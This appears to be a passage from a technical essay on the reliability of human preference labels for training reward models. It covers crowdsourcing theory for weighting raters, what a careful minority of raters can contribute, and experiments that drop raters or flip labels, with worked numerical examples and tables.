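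The researchers sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no real preference, as with the stock greeting scored at 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out, as with the reply about Kanye. In four cases the rater seems to have misread the answer or the task. For example, one person gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that just repeated the prompt. The remaining case looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

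This sorting relies heavily on interpretation. One person scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache at 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. The researchers treated this as a non-attitude, but a rater who skimmed the explanation on one of those occasions could have left the same scores. The researchers also considered the subject of each exchange, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes.

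PluriHarms offers a better test because every rater scored the same prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts. A rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by at least 15 points in 36% of cases, and the median rater's rate was 37%. But they expected a difference in four of the seven pairs. For instance, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30.

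Consistency on these three pairs depended on the subject. For two innocuous questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 11% of raters gave scores more than 15 points apart, compared with 42% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The average score was also 15 points lower for one reactor request than for the other, so raters as a group reacted to the wording. No rater had more than seven pairs, which is too few to tell which raters were consistent.

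To compare individuals, the researchers used a second measure. They divided the variance of a person's scores within one theme, such as privacy, by the variance in random sets of that person's scores. The results formed a continuous spread, with no separate groups of good and bad raters. In a statistical model of these ratios, differences between raters accounted for about 11% of the variance left after allowing for personal traits, and differences between themes for about 51%. These results would be strong evidence against a distinct careful minority if the ratio measured care, but a person who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme also gets a high ratio. Filtering out high-ratio raters changes some majority verdicts on harm, so it matters whether their ratios reflect carelessness or careful distinctions.

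### Whether accuracy changes with a rater's state

All these calculations treat each rater's accuracy as fixed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose instead that a rater's judgments shift with mood, attention and strain, which depend on working conditions. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. Most public evidence of strain among such workers concerns content moderation and safety labelling rather than preference ranking.

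If raters' states vary at random around their usual preferences, they add noise that averages out with more labels. A shift in preferences can persist if many raters work under the same pressures, or rank responses after hours of distressing safety work. Suppose raters prefer a frank answer to a soothing one 70% of the time when rested and 50% of the time when strained. If 40% of the labels come from strained raters, the reward model learns a 62% preference for frankness. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes that estimate more precise but brings it no closer to 70%. Agreement rates would not reveal the problem if the raters shared the shift.

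Stiennon and colleagues checked whether raters' criteria drifted over time. Most batches included comparisons between the same two kinds of summary, and the researchers tracked how often raters preferred each kind. The rate stayed roughly constant, which is evidence against a large collective drift among OpenAI's raters. It does not rule out changes that cancel out across raters, or a rater who is careful in the morning and careless by evening. If such swings within a day are common, the best labels come from many different raters at the times when they are careful, and a developer who looks only for careful people will miss many of those labels.

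## What crowdsourcing theory says a reliable minority can do

Average agreement doesn't show how accurate each rater is, but since the 1970s statisticians have developed ways to estimate this from the labels alone. Their theory also shows how much each rater's vote should count and when a few good raters can make up for many poor ones. Most of this theory concerns tasks with a correct answer, such as sorting images, so it applies to preference data only as far as its assumptions hold there.

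### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The standard crowdsourcing model comes from medicine, where several clinicians may record different answers about the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answer. Their model assumes that every item has one correct label, that each observer has fixed error rates, and that observers err independently.

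For preference pairs, the full model gives each rater one error rate for pairs where answer A is better and another for pairs where B is better. The two rates help to expose a rater who favours whichever answer appears first. A simpler version, the one-coin model, gives each rater a single accuracy, p.

The problem looks circular because counting each rater's mistakes requires the correct labels, and working out the most probable labels requires the raters' accuracies. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The maximisation step estimates each rater's accuracy from the current label probabilities, and the expectation step uses those accuracies to update the probabilities.

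Suppose five raters have labelled the same six pairs:

| Pair | Ann | Bob | Cat | Dan | Eve | Majority | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| 3 | B | B | B | B | A | B | B |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | A | A | A | B | B | A | A |
| 6 | B | B | A | A | A | A | **B** |

The initial guess is the majority verdict on each pair. Ann and Bob each match it on five of the six pairs, so the maximisation step estimates their accuracy at 83%. Cat, Dan and Eve each match it on four, which gives 67%.

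In the expectation step, a vote from an 83% rater is five times as likely if the chosen answer is better than if it is worse. For a 67% rater, it is twice as likely. On pair 6, B lost the vote three to two, but Ann's and Bob's votes together favour B by a factor of 5 × 5 = 25, while the other three favour A by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The odds are therefore 25 to 8 for B, a 76% probability that B is the better answer.

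The next maximisation step takes this into account, raising Ann and Bob to 93% and lowering Cat to 53% and Dan and Eve to 55%. After more rounds, the estimates settle at 100% for Ann and Bob and 50% for everyone else. Two of the five raters then decide every label, and the other three have no effect.

Six pairs are weak evidence for that conclusion. It depends on Ann and Bob agreeing every time, but if all five raters had tossed coins, at least two of them would have matched on every pair about 15% of the time. Ann and Bob would also match if they both always picked the longer answer. More pairs would make a chance match less likely, but they would not rule out a shared habit.

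*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) uses a more direct method, which makes it easier to see where the information comes from. Let s = 2p − 1, where p is a rater's accuracy. A perfect rater has s = 1 and a guesser has s = 0. If two raters err independently, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree is the product of their s values. Suppose Flo and Gus agree 77% of the time, Flo and Hal 59%, and Gus and Hal 56%. The three products are 0.54, 0.18 and 0.12. The square of Flo's s is 0.54 × 0.18 / 0.12 = 0.81, so Flo's s is 0.9 and Flo's accuracy is 95%. The same calculation gives 80% for Gus and 60% for Hal.

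The square root of 0.81 could also be −0.9, which would make Flo right only 5% of the time. The agreement rates fit that answer equally well if Gus and Hal are also wrong more often than right.

EM has a related weakness, in that its result can depend heavily on the initial guess. But Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016) proved in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* that with many raters and good enough initial estimates of their accuracy, a single expectation step achieves the best possible error rate.

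### How much each vote should count

The multiplication in the expectation step leads directly to the best way of weighting votes. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better answer before anyone votes. A rater with accuracy p votes for A with probability p if A is better and with probability 1 − p if B is better. The vote therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p). If raters err independently, their factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The most accurate rule is to give each rater the weight

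w = log(p / (1 − p))

and choose the answer with the larger total. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), who credit this rule to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), give a short proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. A guesser gets a weight of zero. Someone who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so a vote from that person for A counts as evidence for B.

If one rater is right 95% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority vote is right about 80% of the time, which is worse than the best rater alone. The majority is right when the best rater and at least two of the others are right (0.95 × 0.821 = 78%), or when the best rater is wrong and at least three of the others are right (0.05 × 0.475 = 2%).

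With natural logarithms, the expert's weight is 2.94 and each of the others' is 0.41. The four together reach only 1.62, so the expert always outvotes them and the weighted vote is right 95% of the time. Eight 60% raters would have to vote together to overrule the expert. A simple majority vote without the expert would need about 65 of these 60% raters to match the expert's accuracy.

This 65-to-1 ratio applies to settling a single pair. In the invented dataset of ten raters, a careful label was worth only about twenty hurried ones because the aim was to estimate how often one model beats another over many pairs, and many of the errors on individual pairs cancel out.

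The weights depend on each rater's true accuracy, which in practice the developer has to estimate, and the formula is very sensitive to errors near 100%. Suppose raters answer five gold questions each. Someone with 60% accuracy gets all five right about 8% of the time. Their estimated accuracy is then 100%, their weight is infinite, and this mediocre rater overrules everyone else. Among a hundred such raters, about eight would get an infinite weight.

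Berend and Kontorovich study a more cautious rule for small samples, which weights each rater by estimated accuracy minus one half. This caps every weight at 0.5, but it also makes a real expert count for less. Even with perfect estimates, five 60% raters are enough to overrule a 95% rater. The logarithmic weights become safe to use with enough test questions, but measuring a very good rater takes many questions because that rater makes only about one mistake in twenty.

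Burke and Klein (2021) tested several rules for combining answers from simulated workers, most of whom were around 60% accurate, in *Confident in the Crowd*. The majority vote was right 71% of the time. Weighting workers by how often they had agreed with the consensus raised this to 78%, and probabilistic methods did better still. Those methods could also get answers from known experts when they were uncertain, so weighting does not explain all of their improvement.

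### Two crowds with the same collective quality

A developer often has to decide how many labels to buy before knowing who will supply them. Karger, Oh and Shah (2013), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, found that the answer depends mainly on one number, which they call the crowd's collective quality:

q = the average of (2p − 1)² over all raters

With good methods, the number of labels needed per item is proportional to 1/q, where q is the crowd's quality, so a crowd with half the quality needs about twice as many labels.

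A crowd in which 10% of raters are perfect and 90% guess has a q of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. A crowd in which everyone is right 66% of the time has a q of 0.32², which is also about 0.1, so Karger and colleagues' bounds are nearly the same for both. To reach an error rate of at most ε on a large enough dataset, their method needs no more than (32/q) ln(2/ε) labels per item. For the least favourable crowd with a given q, no method can reach that error rate with fewer than (1/(2q)) ln(1/(2ε)). With q = 0.1 and a target error of 5%, the upper bound is about 1,180 labels per item and the lower bound is about 12.

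Bounds a hundredfold apart are useless for planning a budget, although they establish how the number of labels needed grows as quality falls. A developer who knows how accurate each rater is can get a more informative figure by calculating it directly. In the mixed crowd, a weighted vote has to guess only when every rater on a pair is a guesser. With n labels per pair, the error rate is half of 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 22 labels. In the uniform crowd, all weights are equal, and a majority vote among about 25 raters is enough. Both figures fall within the bounds and are close to each other.

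Majority voting needs about ten times as many labels in the mixed crowd as in the uniform one. The number of labels it needs is proportional to 1/μ², where μ is the average of 2p − 1. The uniform crowd has a μ of 0.32, while the mixed crowd has a μ of 0.1 because a random member is right only 55% of the time.

| Crowd | q | μ | Labels per pair for 95% accuracy, majority vote | Same, weighted by known accuracy |
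|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% perfect, 90% guessing | 0.1 | 0.1 | About 270 | 22 |
| Everyone 66% accurate | 0.1 | 0.32 | About 25 | About 25 |

The mixed crowd provides enough information to settle a pair with 22 labels, but a majority vote on those labels would be right only about 68% of the time, because it gives the perfect raters no more weight than the others.

To use the weights, the developer first has to find out who is who, which requires overlap. Suppose each pair gets ℓ labels and each rater labels r pairs, assigned at random. Karger and colleagues' method beats majority voting only if

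(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1

EM and the other methods tested also stopped helping at about this point. If ℓ is the number of labels per pair and r is the number of pairs each rater labels, then with q = 0.1 the product of ℓ − 1 and r − 1 has to exceed 100. With 22 labels per pair, six pairs per rater are enough, but with two labels per pair, each rater has to label at least 102 pairs.

Karger and colleagues also tested their method on a real crowd, with a task much like preference labelling. They asked 28 workers on Mechanical Turk which of two colours was closer to a third, for 50 sets of colours, and took the correct answers from a standard measure of colour difference. The crowd's q was about 0.175, the same as if every worker had been right 71% of the time. By the formula, their method should have started to beat majority voting at about five labels per item, but it did so at about eight.

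The analysis assumes that workers come and go, so nobody can rehire the good ones. Choosing each new task based on earlier answers then helps little in the worst case. Mixing in gold questions can lower costs but doesn't change how they grow. Developers who employ the same people for months can do better. In the mixed crowd, a developer who had identified the perfect raters could keep only those and buy one label per pair instead of 22.

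### How much information a careful tenth supplies

The quantity that Karger and colleagues average is the same (2p − 1)² that measured the value of a label in the ten-rater example, so q also gives a formula for information share. If a group supplies a fraction f of the labels with accuracy p, and everyone else has accuracy r, then

information share = f(2p − 1)² / [f(2p − 1)² + (1 − f)(2r − 1)²]

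Suppose careful raters supply 10% of the labels and are right 95% of the time, while the others are right 70% of the time. If the information in a label is measured by (2r − 1)², where r is the rater's accuracy, the careful raters contribute 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 and the others contribute 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.144. The careful raters therefore supply 36% of the information. They would supply more than half only if the others were right less than 65% of the time, since (2r − 1)² for the others would have to be below 0.09.

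The squared measure suits averages over many pairs, such as one model's win rate against another. Two alternatives suit decisions about individual pairs, and both give accurate raters more credit. One is the expected log-odds, the average amount by which a rater's vote moves the total towards the right answer. This is proportional to (p − ½) log(p/(1 − p)). Berend and Kontorovich proved that a weighted vote is reliable exactly when the sum of this quantity over the raters is large.

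The other alternative comes from Gao and colleagues, who calculated how fast the error of the best possible vote falls as raters join. Each new rater multiplies the error by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the rater is correct. This factor is 0.44 for a rater who is right 95% of the time and 0.92 for one who is right 70% of the time. Its negative logarithm measures how much the rater adds.

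| Measure of information | Value of a 95% label relative to a 70% label | Share supplied by the careful tenth | Others' accuracy below which that share exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2p − 1)² | 5.1 | 36% | 65% |
| Expected log-odds | 7.8 | 46% | 69% |
| Rate at which error falls | 9.5 | 51% | 70.5% |

So whether the careful tenth supplies most of the information can depend on the measure. The two logarithmic measures also depend heavily on how accurate the best raters are. If the careful group were 99% accurate instead of 95%, its share would rise from 36% to 40% by the squared measure, but from 46% to 60% by expected log-odds. Telling 95% accuracy from 99% takes on the order of a hundred gold questions per rater.

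All three thresholds imply a crowd with low accuracy. If the others are right 65% of the time, average accuracy is 68% and two random raters agree only about 56% of the time. At the highest threshold, 70.5%, they agree about 61% of the time, which is still lower than most published agreement rates. If the others are right 83% of the time, average agreement is about 73%, as it was for InstructGPT's contractors, and the careful tenth supplies only 17% of the information by the squared measure. These figures assume that all pairs are equally hard, so they too can fail to reveal a careful minority when many pairs are obvious to everyone.

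Even when careful raters supply a large share of the information, ignoring who they are may lose little of it. Counting every label equally yields roughly μ² of information per label, compared with q under the best weights. If a tenth of labels are 95% accurate and the rest 70%, μ² is 0.2025 and q is 0.225, so equal weighting loses 10% of the information. The loss rises to 38% if the others are at 60%, and to 90% in the mixed crowd of perfect raters and guessers. Finding the careful raters therefore helps a developer much more when the others are close to guessing than when they are only somewhat worse.

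### Two blocs with opposite labels

In all these examples, good raters stand out because their labels agree while the others' errors are scattered. This doesn't work if the others are consistent too. Suppose 60 raters always prefer the shorter answer and 40 always prefer the longer one. Each rater then always agrees with their own bloc and never with the other.

Two explanations fit this data perfectly. Either shorter answers are better, so the 60 are always right and the 40 always wrong, or longer answers are better and the 40 are the ones who are always right. Both give every label in the dataset the same probability, so collecting more labels from the same people can't distinguish them. This is the same ambiguity as in Flo's square root. As Karger and colleagues note, swapping every correct answer and replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the data unchanged.

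They resolve it by assuming that the average rater is right more than half the time. In this example, that means declaring the 60 right. They also suggest defining the correct answer as whatever most of the crowd would choose, which makes the assumption true by definition. Neither option allows for a careful minority that sees what most people miss.

If EM starts from the majority verdicts, it estimates the accuracy of the 40 at zero and gives their votes a negative weight. Each vote they cast for a longer answer then counts as further evidence for the shorter one.

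Blocs in real data are unlikely to disagree about everything, but a partial split causes the same problem. In the earlier case, where a fifth of the pairs contain a fluent but false answer and only a tenth of the raters check the facts, Dawid and Skene's model would rate the fact-checkers as 80% accurate and everyone else as perfect.

A few trusted answers can correct this. If the developer carefully checks 20 random pairs, about four will contain a fluent falsehood. The fact-checkers will match the developer's verdict on all 20, and the other raters will match it on about 16. One verified pair is enough for the two blocs that disagree about everything.

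### What a reliable minority can do against colluding raters

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, turned this idea into a general result. In their setting, raters score items such as translations or student essays between 0 and 1. A fraction α of the raters is reliable, and α can be well below half. The rest may do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The requester, who commissioned the ratings, wants to find the best items and personally judges a small random sample of all the items.

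Without that sample of the requester's own judgments, the task is impossible when fewer than half the raters are reliable. Colluders could copy the reliable raters' pattern of scores but assign the scores to the wrong items, and they would agree with one another just as closely as the reliable raters do. The requester would have no way to tell which group to believe.

The method works because reliable raters roughly agree, so they form one large group with similar scores. If a fraction α of raters are reliable, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. When a fifth are reliable, for example, there are at most five candidates, and the requester can test each against the sample and choose the best. Finding the groups is the hard part, because two raters seldom score the same items. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore fill in the missing scores by looking for simple mathematical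 patterns shared across many raters.

They proved that this recovers, with 99% probability, a set of items almost as good as the true best ones. Suppose the requester wants the best fraction β of the items and accepts a loss of ε in average quality. Then, up to constant factors, each rater has to score 1/(βα³ε⁴) items and the requester has to judge ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²) items. Neither number depends on the number of raters.

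The constant amount of work may still be large. Suppose half the raters are reliable and the requester wants the better half of the items, with a loss of at most 0.2. Leaving out the unknown constants, the formulas give 150 judgments for the requester and 10,000 for each rater. If only a quarter of the raters are reliable, the figure for each rater rises to 80,000. By comparison, the raters for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 averaged at most about 32 labels each. Steinhardt and colleagues think their figure for the raters is probably higher than necessary, and they hope someone can prove a formula that would require only about 35 judgments per rater when half are reliable. For now, the theorem shows that a reliable minority can be enough in principle, but not that the amount of work required is practical.

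In a follow-up, *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) asked how small the reliable group can be when each rater answers a random few yes-or-no questions. If each rater answers ten and the reliable ones never err, just over one rater in 1,024 has to be reliable, because there are 1,024 possible ways to answer ten such questions. When more than one rater in 1,024 gives the correct pattern of answers, fewer than one in 1,024 must give some other pattern, which the method can then rule out. If fewer raters are reliable, the others can make all 1,024 patterns equally common, and the data contains no information. When reliable raters are right only 80% of the time, the required fraction rises to about one in 110.

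For this method to work, enough people have to answer every possible set of ten questions. With 1,000 questions, that takes on the order of 10³⁰ raters, so the result is best understood as a limit on what any method could achieve.

Meister and Valiant's title refers to another use of verified answers, which is to infer the preferences of a particular group. For this use, the answers don't have to come from an authority on what is correct. A company with a large set of anonymous customer ratings could hire a few students to rate some of the products, then use their answers to infer what students in general prefer. If it hired pensioners instead, it could use the same ratings to infer pensioners' preferences. In the example of the two blocs, a developer who verifies one pair is choosing which bloc to follow, not discovering whether shorter answers are better.

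### The assumptions that preference data strains

The theory assumes that each pair has one correct answer. In their survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) list the training of chat models among the theory's applications, but they acknowledge that subjective labels do not always have a correct answer. When they don't, a rater's estimated accuracy measures only how closely the rater matches the dominant taste, so giving an unusual rater a low weight discounts an opinion rather than an error.

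Raters also have to err independently. Five independent raters who are each right 80% of the time reach the correct majority verdict 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many raters there are. Berend and Kontorovich regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption behind the optimal weights. Preference raters have many reasons to make the same mistakes, including that they follow the same instructions and tend to like fluent or confident answers.

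Most versions of the theory also treat all pairs as equally hard. A rater who gets difficult pairs will disagree with others more often and look less accurate than an equally careful rater who gets easier ones. Some later models add a difficulty parameter for each item, but this means estimating more parameters from the same labels.

Overlap is the easiest condition to check. If raters are all about 84% accurate, as 73% agreement would suggest, q is about 0.46, and the formula requires only two labels per pair and six pairs per rater. MultiPref has four labels per pair and an average of about 184 per rater, so it would meet the condition even if every rater were only 61% accurate. HelpSteer3 had at least three labels per pair and about 19 or more per rater, so accuracies a little above 70% would be enough. These checks are rough because the formula assumes random assignment and equal workloads.

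Most of InstructGPT's pairs have only one label, so ℓ − 1 is zero and they fail the condition however good the raters were. *REALM* (2026) notes that combining labels is undefined in this case, and its method instead estimates rater reliability while training the model.

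## Experiments that remove raters or add label errors

Crowdsourcing theory shows when a careful minority could supply most of the information in a dataset. Researchers have to change the labels and retrain the model to find out whether it depends on such a minority. Only a few experiments have removed real raters, while many more have flipped labels to imitate careless ones, which doesn't show how careless real raters are.

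### Leaving out the raters who agreed least

OpenAI ran the most direct test during its 2020 work on summaries. In an appendix, Stiennon and colleagues report that "leaving out workers with poorer agreement rates did not help" the reward model's accuracy. They don't say how many workers they left out, what agreement rate they used as the cutoff, or how much the accuracy changed.

The excluded raters were probably not very bad. Besides firing its lowest performers, OpenAI required everyone to pass a paid trial with minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers. Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters.

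A rough calculation shows why removing moderately weak raters doesn't help. Suppose the weakest fifth are right 75% of the time and the others 86%. Their leads over guessing, 2p − 1 where p is accuracy, are 0.5 and 0.72. If every label counts equally, the usable evidence is about the number of labels times the square of the average lead. With everyone included, 1,000 labels provide 457 units of evidence. Without the weakest fifth, the remaining 800 provide 415, a loss of 9%. Dropping those raters would help only if they were right less than about 67% of the time. In general, dropping a small group helps only if its lead is less than about half of everyone else's.

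OpenAI's result is therefore some evidence that the pool was not a few careful raters and many who guessed, because leaving out the guessers would then have helped. The evidence is weaker if some raters had low agreement because they noticed what others missed.

Dropping individual low-confidence labels made the reward model worse. Raters gave their confidence on a nine-point scale, and for each rater the researchers worked out the level above which labels should match the researchers' own 80% of the time. Labels below that level still improved the model, though less than confident ones did.

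Taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but it uses three labels on one pair. If each rater is 84% accurate, the majority is right 93% of the time, and its vote is worth 0.74 units by the same measure. Three single labels on different pairs are worth 1.39 units in total. OpenAI usually bought single labels to cover as many comparisons as possible.

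### Testing models on people they have not seen

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of unseen raters, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels were in the training data. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to the raters.

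Each round also removed a fifth of the raters. If the dataset's quality had depended on a few people in one group, results should have been much worse in the round without them, and the published margin of 0.9 points makes a large drop unlikely. But the researchers didn't group people by quality. If careful raters were spread over all five groups, every round still had most of them.

When people write the data, models can do much worse on examples from writers whose work wasn't in the training set. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets of questions or sentences written by crowdworkers. They trained BERT, a small language model, without certain writers' examples, then tested it on those examples. They also held out random sets of the same size, so a smaller training set can't explain the differences.

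| Dataset | Writers | Busiest writer's share of examples | Change in accuracy, busiest writer held out | Change, five minor writers held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 24% | −0.9 points | −12.4 to −23.3 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 17.1% | +4.2 points | −9.5 to +6.5 points |
| MNLI | 380 | 9.6% | −2.5 points | −4.6 to +2.5 points |

The 23-point fall in OpenBookQA occurred when the researchers held out five people who had together written 0.8% of the questions, or about 44. Holding out the busiest writer, who had written 24% of the questions, made no measurable difference to how well the model did on that person's questions.

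Some writers produce harder questions, so Geva and colleagues separated difficulty from style by moving between 10% and 30% of a held-out writer's examples into the training data while keeping the training set the same size. For the five busiest writers in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining examples rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points. In MNLI, which has over 400,000 examples, it barely changed. The model had therefore been learning individual writers' habits in the two smaller datasets. BERT could also often identify from the text alone which of the busiest writers had produced a question.

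A person who writes a question chooses its topic, wording and wrong options. If they tend to make the right option the longest, a model can recognise their style and use the habit to guess the answer. A rater who picks between two machine-written answers adds only a choice, and the training data usually doesn't identify the rater. A model can learn to favour long answers from many such choices, but it can't easily link that preference to particular raters. This may be why InstructGPT's reward models lost only 2.8 points on unseen raters. Raters who also write the prompts, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, are more like question writers, because a model can link the style of a prompt to its writer's preferences.

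### Removing the best raters

These experiments removed poor raters, random groups or busy writers. To test whether the quality of the data depends on a careful minority, researchers would have to remove the best raters, separately remove the same number of labels at random for comparison, and retrain the model each time. No published study appears to have done this with preference data.

The result would depend heavily on how accurate the other raters are. Suppose a tenth of the raters are right 95% of the time and the others 83%. By the measure used above, removing the careful tenth loses 16% of the usable evidence, compared with 10% for a random tenth. A difference that small would be hard to detect in a model's test scores. If the others were right only 60% of the time, the loss would be 51%, which would be easy to detect.

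*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, reports the closest recent experiment, in which the same raters labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved an existing reward model by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines and AI-written notes on the task and the qualities to look for, the gain was 1.1 points. The three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so this is only suggestive evidence that a rater's care depends partly on the instructions and tools provided. If it does, a minority who seem careful may just have better working conditions.

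### What happens as labels are flipped

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports the widely repeated figure that ten more percentage points of label noise can lower a chat model's win rate by 30 points. If that were true of ordinary datasets, a few careful raters could make an enormous difference.

The researchers trained a model with 770 million parameters, very small by current standards, to write summaries and chat replies. A larger model stood in for true human preferences. It supplied the correct labels, so the researchers could set the error rate exactly, and it judged how often the trained model's output was better than the starting model's.

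Win rate fell by 20 to 30 points only when more than 40% of the labels were already wrong. When less than 30% were wrong, adding ten points of noise lowered it by less than ten points. With 45% of labels wrong, training still produced a model that won more than half its comparisons. The paper's abstract gives the 30-point figure without the 40% condition, and *Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the figure without it too.

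In later experiments on real preference data, models also tolerated moderate noise, though how much depended on the measure. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu trained two reward models on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data with various shares of the labels flipped. For the smaller model, which had 86 million parameters, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving at 16% flipped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one, which had two billion parameters.

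Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 replies to each prompt, and scored the chosen replies with a reward model trained on unflipped labels. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and vanished at 50%. Yet the damaged models' own scores for their chosen replies kept rising as they had more replies to choose from.

In an older paper, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), the model's accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%. The model started only 13.6 points above chance, so it lost about 60% of that lead. The labels lost proportionally more, since flipping 40% of them removes 80% of their lead over chance.

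All these percentages refer to flips added to labels that already contained errors. Wu's 50 participants agreed with Anthropic's original labels only 56.1% of the time. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random brings the total error rate to 40%.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to simulating careless raters. They used NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 to +3 to show which answer is better and by how much, and replaced some labels with random values from that scale. A random value reverses a clear preference three times in seven, so replacing a quarter of the labels reverses only about a tenth of the preferences.

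| Labels replaced at random | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

RewardBench and RM-Bench are standard tests of whether a reward model gives the better answer a higher score. The 75% row is the most relevant to a careful minority. A quarter of the original labels, mixed with three times as many random ones, still produced about 60% of the improvement over random labels on RewardBench and about 70% on RM-Bench. So a reward model can get most of its improvement from a minority of informative labels when the rest are random, though this doesn't show that real raters divide into an informative minority and a random majority.

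The differences between neighbouring rows are less certain. In a separate test, the researchers moved labels up or down by one step, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it. RewardBench accuracy was 80.8% when they moved three quarters of the labels and 84.6% when they moved all of them. More noise should not raise accuracy, so gaps of about four points may be due to chance. The test also suggests that it matters little whether raters say "better" or "slightly better", at least with the researchers' own training method, which learns from the data how large a gap in score each step represents.

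### Why random errors average out and patterned errors do not

If a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones on every kind of pair, as long as ε is below a half. Their lead is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to learn equally well. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. A large dataset can make up for the lower noise rates. This explains why the losses Gao and colleagues found were mild at first and became steep near 50%.

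Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved a version of this for direct preference optimization and related methods. In their simplified setting, examples form two clusters, and each cluster has its own correct answer. The error on new examples stays close to zero as long as

ε ≤ ½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

Here N is the number of labels, γ measures how tight the clusters are, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. If C and γ are both 1, for example, the limit is about 41% noise with 10,000 labels and 49% with a million. If the clusters are loose, with a γ of 0.1, there is no guarantee at any noise level with 10,000 labels, and the limit is about 42% with a million. More data makes up for random errors, but much more slowly when good and bad answers are hard to tell apart.

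If the developer knows the flip rate, the training formula can allow for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes a method called robust DPO. Write L for the usual training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L(label as given) − ε × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this weighted loss equals the loss on the correct labels. At 20% noise, the given label gets a weight of 1.33 and its reverse gets −0.33. At 45%, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, so chance variation in the labels has a much larger effect. At 50%, the labels carry no information about the correct ones, and the formula divides by zero.

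Neither more data nor this correction helps when the errors follow a pattern. Imagine two datasets of 100,000 pairs, each with 10% of its labels wrong. In both, 10,000 of the pairs include an answer that cites an invented source. The first dataset's errors are random, so about 9,000 of the labels on those pairs are right, and the reward model learns to score answers with invented sources lower. In the second, all the errors fall on those pairs because raters always prefer the answer with the impressive citation. The reward model then learns to score those answers higher, and more labels from the same raters reinforce that error.

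The second dataset would even look better in testing. If the same raters label the test pairs, a reward model trained on the first dataset can match at most about 90% of their choices, while one trained on the second can match all of them. A chat model trained with the second reward model would then learn to invent sources, so errors in a tenth of the pairs could affect far more than a tenth of its answers.

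Suppose a tenth of the raters check sources. If everyone else always prefers the answer with the invented source, only 10% of the labels on those pairs are right, and a model trained with equal weights learns the wrong rule with or without the careful raters. If the others guess instead, 55% of the labels are right. Over 10,000 pairs, that is about ten standard errors above chance, which is easily enough for a model to learn from. Without the careful raters, the labels fall to chance. A careful minority can therefore determine what ordinary training teaches only where the others' errors are scattered. Even then, removing the minority would change overall accuracy on similarly labelled test pairs by only about half a percentage point, because the affected pairs are a tenth of the total. A loss that small could easily go unnoticed in the headline scores of most label-flipping experiments.

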